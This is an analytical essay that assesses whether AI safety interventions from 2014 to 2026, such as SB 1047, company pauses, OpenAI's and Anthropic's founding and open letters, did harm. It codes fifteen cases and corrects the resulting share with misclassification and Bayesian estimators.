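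But Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed with the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026. Cowen had expected the rush of state bills to end in a single, milder federal law, as similar rushes had in the past. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws, and in September 2026 Garekar still described Congress as divided and inactive.

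Opposition may well have hardened, but it did not stop legislation, which weakens the verdict of harm. A critic can still object that SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, with no annual audits and no special liability for catastrophes. If lawmakers chose a transparency law because the stronger SB 1047 had failed, that bill may have prevented a better law.

Whether that matters depends on how soon AI will become dangerous. Amodei has argued that transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the right place to start because they produce the evidence lawmakers need for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this gradual approach doesn't fit Amodei's own timeline.

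He has since called for measures that go further than SB 1047 did. At the end of November 2026, he said the government should be able to halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). He also wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The Business Times thinks the Democrats' sweeping victories in the midterm elections have made some kind of safety law more likely, which is another cause unrelated to the vetoed bill.

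SB 53 is nevertheless the best case here for linking an earlier action to a later success. Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise on what should replace it, and their report helped to shape SB 53. That group would not have existed without SB 1047, but California might have passed a similar or stronger law anyway. To prove that SB 1047 backfired, a critic would need evidence that the fund's donors organised because of the bill rather than because AI had become a much bigger business.

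### Does caution only slow the careful?

Some warnings of harm apply to a whole type of action. One of the oldest is that only cautious companies will slow down voluntarily, letting reckless ones take the lead. METR raised it in 2023. In June 2026, *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* left it out of the main list because it seemed "somewhat falsified". Its main reasons were that Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for caution, had taken the lead, and that people worried less than they had a year or two earlier about China overtaking the United States.

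Anthropic's success counts against the simplest version of the worry, that careful companies lose. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But its lead is weak evidence about whether slowing down hurts a company, because its old scaling policy never seems to have made it pause.

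Better tests have only just begun. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News reports that no incident prompted the delay, that smaller-scale research continued, and that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

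If Anthropic loses its lead in 2027, that will support the worry, though the company could also fall behind for another reason. Investors didn't seem alarmed at first. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 percent that day, but they had fallen the week before, and Reuters had reported that the company was about to make an announcement about encryption.

The people involved still believe the pressure is real. The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave itself permission in 2025 to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. It also says that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. If that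 is right, the pause delayed OpenAI somewhat without settling the question it was meant to answer.

One solution is for all the companies to slow down together without breaking antitrust law, so lawyers such as Seul and colleagues now write guides to safety pacts. The other is a law that binds every American company, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. They learn from the answers of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work and sometimes steal secrets. If American progress slows, they have less to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use the same argument to support starting with American rules and seeking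 an international agreement later.

How much a pause would shrink the American lead depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying. Suppose the lead is 6.5 months and American companies stop improving their models for six months. If Chinese progress didn't depend on copying at all, the lead would shrink to half a month. If half of it depended on copying, Chinese companies would gain only three months, leaving a lead of 3.5 months. The one-half is invented, and the true figure could change during a pause, because companies that run out of things to copy may put more effort into their own research. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

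These are forecasts, and Lifland and colleagues are arguing for a policy they favour. Still, the warning has lost some force, because its prediction about who would lead has done badly and there is now a plausible reason to think that slowing the leaders would also slow their rivals. A stronger conclusion would require observing rivals while a leading company is paused, to see whether the pause makes them speed up.

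### A charge withdrawn in the comments

The quickest reversal of a verdict here concerns one person's conduct. Ngo claimed that Amodei wouldn't hold back the scaling laws paper, then retracted the claim. One reader told him that the paper had been delayed for six months before publication. Another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it, and asked whether Ngo knew otherwise.

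Ngo had only inferred the claim from Amodei's role as the team's leader and the paper's senior author. He still found it odd that a paper could come out against the wishes of the team's leader, and suspected that the source was being too kind. But he decided the claim was no longer strong enough to include, and marked it as retracted in the essay.

That charge is overturned, but a related one remains. Elsewhere in *What just happened?*, Ngo still says that Amodei released the paper before leaving OpenAI and that it did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible. If so, publication may have sped up AI whether or not Amodei intended that. But it is unclear how much those academics learned from the paper that they wouldn't have learned from GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later.

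The retraction makes Ngo's other factual claims a little more credible, because he corrected this one in public when readers challenged it. It also shows how easily someone can mistake an inference about motive for a fact. Two strangers happened to know something about this paper, but perhaps nobody knew enough to correct his guesses about other people's motives.

### Which verdicts lasted

The table sets each finding beside one feature of the verdict, whether the person who made it explained how the harm would come about.

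| Verdict | When people made it | Mechanism? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding GPT-2 spread fear and obstructed science | February 2019 | Yes | Weakened |
| The pause letter fed hype about AI | March 2023 | Yes | Undecidable |
| Voluntary caution slows only careful companies | 2023 | Yes | Weakened |
| Dismissing Altman threw away the board's influence | November 2023 | Yes | Upheld on control of OpenAI, undecidable on catastrophe |
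| The safety movement had died | May 2024 | No | Overturned |
| SB 1047 hardened opposition to regulation | After the 2024 veto | Yes | Weakened |
| Amodei wouldn't hold back the scaling laws paper | 2026 | No | Overturned |

Neither of the overturned verdicts gave a mechanism for the harm. Cowen described a mood, and Ngo guessed at a motive. The other verdicts gave later readers something to check, and at least part of each has held up or is still unresolved. People also still take seriously two verdicts on AI companies, both of which gave a mechanism. Hoffman explained in 2017 how OpenAI could make competition worse, and Habryka explained in 2023 how RLHF could bring in investment.

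This is very thin support for a rule. If two of the seven verdicts were bound to fail, and mechanisms made no difference, the chance that the two failures would be exactly the two verdicts without a mechanism is 1 in 21. But whoever fills in such a table already knows which verdicts failed, and may be stricter when looking for a mechanism in those. The seven are also famous cases, not a random sample, and changing one entry would break the pattern.

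A verdict's age is even harder to interpret. A verdict that people have defended since 2017 has had more chances to fail than one from last summer. But people forget old warnings that came to nothing, so the ones they still quote look more accurate than old warnings in general. Hoffman's verdict has lasted in that people still find it convincing, but that doesn't prove that founding OpenAI did net harm.

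A dated prediction would be the best test of a verdict, but none of the seven contains one. Garekar came close in September 2026, when she judged major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. But she gave no date, and readers could disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was serious enough to count.

The companies in the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Critics who think the accord will do harm by taking the place of a law could do better by writing down now which bill they expect it to stop, and by when.

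## A trial count of real cases

A proper count needs two coders, a long list of cases that they finish before looking for verdicts, and a random sample of the obscure cases. The count below has none of these. It applies the same steps to a short list of famous actions, mainly to find out which choices change the answer most.

The 16 candidates were chosen as the best-known examples of ten kinds of intervention from 2014 to 2024, before any of them was coded. Four are research programmes, because research employs more than half the field, and every other kind has one or two entries. The other 12 are a book, a conference, two company foundings, a grant, a decision to withhold a model, two open letters, a company policy, the first government safety institutes (counted as one entry) and two government measures.

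Timelines Wiki's yearly highlights, which stop at 2023, mention ten of the 16. Choosing the "best-known" actions is partly subjective, and another compiler might have picked the Bletchley summit over the safety institutes. The rule also favours actions that people still argue about, so the results are weak evidence about small grants.

The count excludes one candidate, the US government's October 2022 restrictions on sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, because reducing risks from AI wasn't the government's main purpose. That leaves fifteen entries. Critics say the restrictions push China to build its own chip industry and make the two countries less likely to agree on limits. Supporters say they leave Chinese companies with less computing power, which gives American ones more room to be careful.

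### A book and a conference

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be very hard to control, partly because great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that summer and added, "We need to be super careful with AI." According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom's supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, which helped start the environmental movement.

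The fullest argument that Bostrom's book did good is *AI*, a case study that his own university, Oxford, submitted to a national research assessment. *AI* reports that the book sold more than 250,000 copies and that the head of Open Philanthropy said it helped convince him AI risk was important. By 2020 the foundation had committed about $115 million to the problem. Oxford had an interest in making the book's influence look large and good. *AI* also lists as an achievement that a House of Lords committee, after hearing from Bostrom, recommended more funding for PhD places in AI. Anyone who considers faster AI progress harmful would count that against the book.

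The case against the book is that it made superintelligence sound like a prize. Bostrom argued that the first team to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) compares this with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Sam Altman recommended the book ten months before OpenAI's launch. But Musk has said that in college he already counted AI among the things that would most affect humanity's future, so he might have got involved without the book.

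Palladium blames such warnings for inspiring OpenAI and cites Bostrom's book as one of the fuller statements of the argument. But it blames the movement's warnings in general, not the book, so its criticism doesn't count against this entry.

The Future of Life Institute held its Puerto Rico conference on 2–5 January 2015. Galef (2015) wrote in *AI Conference* that it brought leading AI builders together with experts in economics, law and ethics to find promising directions for research. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, credited the conference with producing an open letter on research priorities, which gained more than 5,000 signatures, and Musk's $10 million for safety research. One of the centre's researchers had helped to draft the letter, so its assessment isn't independent.

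That December, Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015) listed the book's growing popularity, the conference, Musk's donation and the launch of OpenAI as successes of the year. A critic of OpenAI could read the same list as a chain of causes, in which the book alarmed Musk, the conference gave him something to fund, and by the end of the year he was helping to found an AI company. To show that the conference did harm, the critic would need evidence that it made Musk more likely to help found OpenAI.

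### Research programmes and a company

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, described practical problems that machine learning researchers could start on at once, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase or cheating to earn its reward. The paper helped make safety a respectable research subject. Ngo, in *What just happened?*, calls it an early step towards the pragmatic style of alignment research that he blames for speeding up AI. Amodei later scaled up GPT-3, and two of his co-authors also did important later work: Paul Christiano on RLHF, and John Schulman with the team that built ChatGPT. But Ngo doesn't say that the paper itself did harm, and all three could have done their later work without it.

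Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Ngo praises the early work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic as valuable science, although he thinks most of what the company calls alignment research is not. According to *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, people now worry that interpretability could speed up AI, as they once worried about RLHF. Someone who understands how a model works may be able to build a better one, but this possibility doesn't show that interpretability has done harm. The first part of *Have we already lost?* also says that some of the field's more ambitious technical plans haven't worked, which is a complaint about failure rather than harm.

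*Dangerous-capability evaluations* test whether a model could, for example, help make a biological weapon or hack into a computer network. In the 2024 plan that *Have we already lost?* describes, they were meant to help build political will and to show companies when a model had become dangerous enough to trigger their voluntary commitments. Critics fear that evaluations also speed up AI, perhaps by giving developers a target, or that passing a test creates a false sense of security. Nobody quoted so far has shown that either has happened on a large scale.

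The founding of Anthropic in 2021 is easier to code on speed, because even a defender of the company, a reader of *What just happened?*, wrote, "Yes, capabilities were accelerated". The reader argued, though, that Anthropic had done more good alignment work than whatever company would have taken its place. The reader may have conceded too much, since Anthropic's founders might have done much the same capabilities work at OpenAI. *Have we already lost?* complains instead that the safety community "went 'all-in' on Anthropic" and lost its independence, but it also counts Anthropic's improved chance of taking and keeping the lead among the reasons for hope.

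### The extinction statement and the safety institutes

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

The strongest objection is that this kind of talk draws attention away from other problems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes it seem more urgent than democratic governance, the environment and holding companies to account. The best defence is that milder warnings have also failed. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes years of watching people in policy raise smaller dangers, such as chatbots that help bioterrorists,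 with little effect. It adds that there may not be time to move the public gradually from concern about familiar problems to concern about extinction. Both arguments are about this way of talking in general, and neither measures the effects of the 2023 statement.

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes that November. The British one grew out of a government taskforce on AI models, and the American one followed an executive order. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. They give governments technical staff who can test models without working for the companies that make them.

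Palladium warned in 2025 that a government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for military purposes instead of stopping it. The essay mentions safety advocates in key British and American government jobs, so the institutes are an obvious place to look for this effect. The warning is still a forecast, but a critic could confirm it by showing that an institute's advice led to a military AI programme that would not otherwise have existed.

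### The codes

The codes in this table are the judgement of a single coder who already knew how the famous cases had turned out. *Speed* means the speed of AI progress, so an action that brought powerful AI sooner counts as harmful. *Response* means the quality of the public and government response. An asterisk marks the codes most open to dispute.

| Intervention | Evidence of praise | Strongest claim of harm | Strongest defence | Speed | Response |
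|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Musk | Such warnings inspired AI companies | Made AI risk a serious subject | No verdict* | Reaffirmed |
| Puerto Rico conference, 2015 | Organisers and guests only | May have drawn Musk further into AI | Led to a research agenda and new money | No verdict | Reaffirmed, by insiders |
| OpenAI's founding, 2015 | A safety non-profit | Started or sped up a race | ChatGPT woke up the policy world | Reversed | Reaffirmed* |
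| "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Later praise only | Began a shift that sped up AI | Made safety respectable research | No verdict | No verdict |
| Grant to OpenAI, 2017 | The funder only | Strengthened OpenAI | Bought a board seat; OpenAI had other money | No verdict* | No verdict |
| RLHF, from 2017 | Yudkowsky, on a follow-up paper | Helped to make ChatGPT a success | Models behave better; others would have built it | Reversed | No verdict |
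| Withholding GPT-2, 2019 | Outside researchers | Spread fear and obstructed science | Practice for more dangerous models | Reaffirmed* | Contested |
| Anthropic's founding, 2021 | Later praise only | Added a competitor to the race | More alignment work than a rival would do | Reversed* | No verdict |
| Interpretability at Anthropic, from 2021 | Later praise only | Could help people build stronger models | Valuable science | No verdict | No verdict |
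| Pause letter, 2023 | Yudkowsky | Fed hype about AI | Asked openly for a slowdown | Judged to have changed nothing | Contested |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Signatories only | Crowds out other problems | Milder warnings failed | No verdict | No verdict |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Insiders only | Took the place of stronger laws | Became a model for laws | No verdict | Reaffirmed |
| Capability evaluations, from 2023 | Insiders only | Could speed up AI or reassure falsely | Safety commitments need tests | No verdict | No verdict |
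| Safety institutes, 2023 | Participants only | Could draw governments into a race | Testing by people outside the companies | No verdict | No verdict |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Hinton and Bengio | Hardened opposition to regulation | Led to SB 53 | No verdict | Contested |

The codes for speed are most certain for RLHF and OpenAI's founding. Christiano and Oliver Habryka agreed that RLHF brought AI forward, but disagreed about whether it did so by days or by months. Ngo and Karen Hao also agree that OpenAI sped up AI, and disagree only about how much.

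A comment on *What just happened?* isn't enough to count Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI as reversed. The commenter wrote that the funding had made the global situation significantly worse, but relied on other writers without naming them or giving their reasons.

GPT-2's code is odd because Anima Anandkumar's complaint that OpenAI was obstructing science counts in GPT-2's favour, since slower research is good on this measure. She also accused the company of hype, which could have sped up AI. OpenAI's favourable code on response is weak too, because it rests on a hedged remark by one of McLean's interviewees and OpenAI later opposed SB 1047.

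Only six entries have praise that clearly comes from outside the action: the book, OpenAI's founding, RLHF, the withholding of GPT-2, the pause letter and SB 1047. The strict rule would drop the other nine until someone found similar praise for them. Newspapers and forums of the time probably contain such praise for most of the nine, so all nine stay on the list provisionally.

### The share, computed several ways

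On speed, three of the 15 entries count as reversed. Two more have been judged and count as harmless: the withholding of GPT-2, which is reaffirmed, and the pause letter, which Tyler Cowen judged to have achieved nothing. The other ten have no verdict. On response, none count as reversed, three are contested, four are reaffirmed and eight have no verdict.

Merging related entries reduces the 15 to seven groups:

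- OpenAI: its founding, the grant, RLHF and GPT-2
- Anthropic: its founding and its interpretability research
- Early warnings: *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico
- The two open letters of 2023
- Testing: evaluations, scaling policies and the safety institutes
- "Concrete Problems"
- SB 1047

A group takes the worst code of any entry in it.

| Entries counted | Share harmful on speed | Share harmful on response |
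|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 3 of 15 = 20% | 0 to 3 of 15 = 0–20% |
| Judged entries only | 3 of 5 = 60% | 0 to 3 of 7 = 0–43% |
| Seven merged groups | 2 of 7 = 29% | 0 to 3 of 7 = 0–43% |
| Only the six with outside praise | 2 of 6 = 33% | 0 to 3 of 6 = 0–50% |

The first figure also depends on how disputed cases are coded. It falls from 20 to 13 percent if Anthropic's founding is not counted as a reversal, and rises to 33 percent if Anthropic's founding, *Superintelligence* and the 2017 grant are all counted.

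No entry looks bad on both measures. The reversals on speed are two companies and a research programme, while the disputes about response concern a withheld model, a letter and a bill. No single standard supports combining the two sets, though a hostile critic could do so and claim that six of the 15, or 40 percent, had backfired. That figure is still convenient for showing how the corrections work.

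Safety knowledge relative to capability would be another useful measure, but most of the evidence is about the field as a whole. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), for example, argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. A coder can't apply that judgement to a particular grant or letter.

### Correcting for wrong verdicts

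So far the count assumes that every verdict is right. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction. It needs two rates:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful interventions that critics call harmful.
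- *Specificity* is the share of all other interventions that critics don't call harmful.

The observed share mixes correct accusations with false ones:

> observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

> true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the hostile critic's judgments have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.75, the 40 percent figure implies a true share of (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.55 = 0.27. In a list of 100 interventions, about 27 would have done harm, and the critic would have caught 22 of them. The critic would also have wrongly judged 18 of the other 73 harmful. Almost half of the 40 accusations would then be false, even though the critic was right about most interventions.

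In a real example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 percent. When other researchers had compared the rapid test with a more reliable laboratory method, it detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated share infected to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The uncertainty was larger than the estimate because the comparison included so few uninfected people.

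Nobody can look up whether founding OpenAI did net harm, so AI safety has no equivalent of the laboratory method, and neither rate is known. The best anyone can do is try a range of values, as in this table for the 20 percent figure on speed.

| Sensitivity | Specificity 1.00 | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 67% | 50% | 0% |

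If critics wrongly condemn one in five harmless interventions, false accusations alone would account for all three reversals. A specificity below 0.80 would give an impossible negative share in every row. Edwards and colleagues advise dropping such combinations, since they could not have produced the observed result. The formula also fails when critics condemn harmful and harmless actions equally often, because the denominator is zero and the verdicts don't help distinguish the two.

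The bottom row is plausible. Ten of the 15 entries have no verdict on speed but count as cleared by critics. If some of them did harm, critics missed it, and that alone makes sensitivity low.

Sensitivity probably also varies by type of action, since people scrutinise company foundings far more than research papers. Correcting each type separately would address this, but 15 entries are too few. Even if sensitivity were known to be 0.60 and specificity 0.90, the corrected figure of 20 percent would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points.

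It is tempting to borrow a specificity from the 8 percent of medical reversals that later reviews refuted. That would be a mistake. The 8 percent is the share of accusations that were wrong, while specificity is about how often harmless practices escape accusation. The medical figure corresponds to what *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls the positive predictive value, the chance that a positive result is correct. It leads to a different formula:

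> true share = observed share × positive predictive value ÷ sensitivity

With a predictive value of 0.92, the 20 percent becomes 31 percent if sensitivity is 0.60 and 61 percent if it is 0.30. But medical verdicts come from randomised trials, so verdicts on AI safety are probably wrong more often, which would lower both percentages.

### Starting from the rate in other fields

Fifteen cases are so few that it makes sense to combine them with what people knew beforehand. The *beta-binomial* method does this by treating prior knowledge as a number of imaginary cases. If the prior is worth *a* harmful cases out of *m*, and the data contain *h* harmful cases out of *n*, then:

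> updated estimate = (*a* + *h*) ÷ (*m* + *n*)

Suppose experience elsewhere suggests that about 10 percent of well-meant interventions do harm, and an evaluator gives this the weight of 20 cases, for a prior of 2 in 20. Adding the hostile critic's 6 in 15 gives (2 + 6) ÷ (20 + 15) = 8 ÷ 35, or 23 percent. The estimate is closer to the prior's 10 percent than to the critic's 40 because the prior counts as 20 cases and the critic's count covers only 15.

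The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible share is. Its parameters here are 8 and 27, the numbers of harmful and harmless cases in the combined total. Epitools, a set of online calculators for disease surveys, starts with one case on each side, which amounts to a prior of 1 in 2. It uses the beta distribution for random samples, but the cases here come from a list of famous ones, which isn't a random sample.

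This table applies the method to the 3 in 15 on speed.

| Prior | Weight of the prior | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crime prevention: 3.8% of studies found harm | 574 cases | 4% |
| The same rate | 20 cases | 11% |
| Medical care: about 10% harmful, by one rough estimate | 20 cases | 14% |
| Medical reversals: 40% of tests of established practice | 20 cases | 31% |
| Almost no prior knowledge: 1 in 2 | 2 cases | 24% |

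Depending on the prior, the same 15 codes give estimates from 4 to 31 percent. In the first row the prior far outweighs the data, which would be reasonable only if founding an AI company were much like running a mentoring scheme. The 40 percent figure is unsuitable because it includes practices that did no good but also no harm. A prior of 10 percent with the weight of 20 cases seems the most defensible, but only because no better figure is available. This prior gives an estimate of 14 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 27 percent.

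That interval still assumes the codes are right. A fuller calculation would also put probability distributions on sensitivity and specificity. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several standard intervals treat both rates as known exactly, while the original one allows for uncertainty but performs poorly. For this list, though, the fuller calculation would mostly turn guesses about the two rates into an interval that looks precise.

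### Cases that aren't independent

The update also wrongly treats the 15 entries as independent evidence. OpenAI's founding made the 2017 grant possible, gave Christiano somewhere to develop RLHF, and brought together the people who later founded Anthropic. Without OpenAI, the count might have included none of the three reversals on speed.

The verdicts are also connected. Ngo presents the histories of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as a single argument, and in *What just happened?* he dismisses Christiano's defence of RLHF for reasons he says Habryka "explained well". Two critics who share an argument provide less evidence than two who reached the same conclusion independently.

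Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of cases:

> effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*g* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *g* is the size of the group that the average entry belongs to, and *ρ* is the correlation within groups, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (every entry in a group has the same outcome). For the seven groups above, *g* is 2.6. Nobody has measured *ρ*. If it is 0.5, the 15 entries count as about 8.3 independent ones, and if it is 1, they count as about 5.8.

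If the 15 cases count as 8.3 effective cases, the hostile critic's 40 percent becomes 3.3 in 8.3 instead of 6 in 15. Combining that with the prior of 2 in 20 gives 19 percent instead of 23. The estimate based on 3 in 15 falls less, from 14 percent to 13, because that count was already closer to the prior.

### The range

In the trial count, 3 of 15 cases (20 percent) were reversals on speed. A reasonable range is 11 to 33 percent. The low end comes from applying a modest prior based on crime prevention, and the high end from also counting *Superintelligence* and the 2017 grant as reversals. For public and government response, the range is 0 to 20 percent, depending on how many of the three contested entries count as reversals.

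The result depends most on how the coder treats the ten entries that have no verdict on speed. The share is 20 percent if all ten are harmless, 60 percent if the coder leaves them out, and 87 percent if they all did harm. The priors in the table and the disputed codes change the result much less. The range of 11 to 33 percent therefore depends on the assumption that most of the ten did no harm. The best way to test that assumption would be to investigate the ten entries, starting with capability evaluations and interpretability research, since people already suspect both of speeding up AI.
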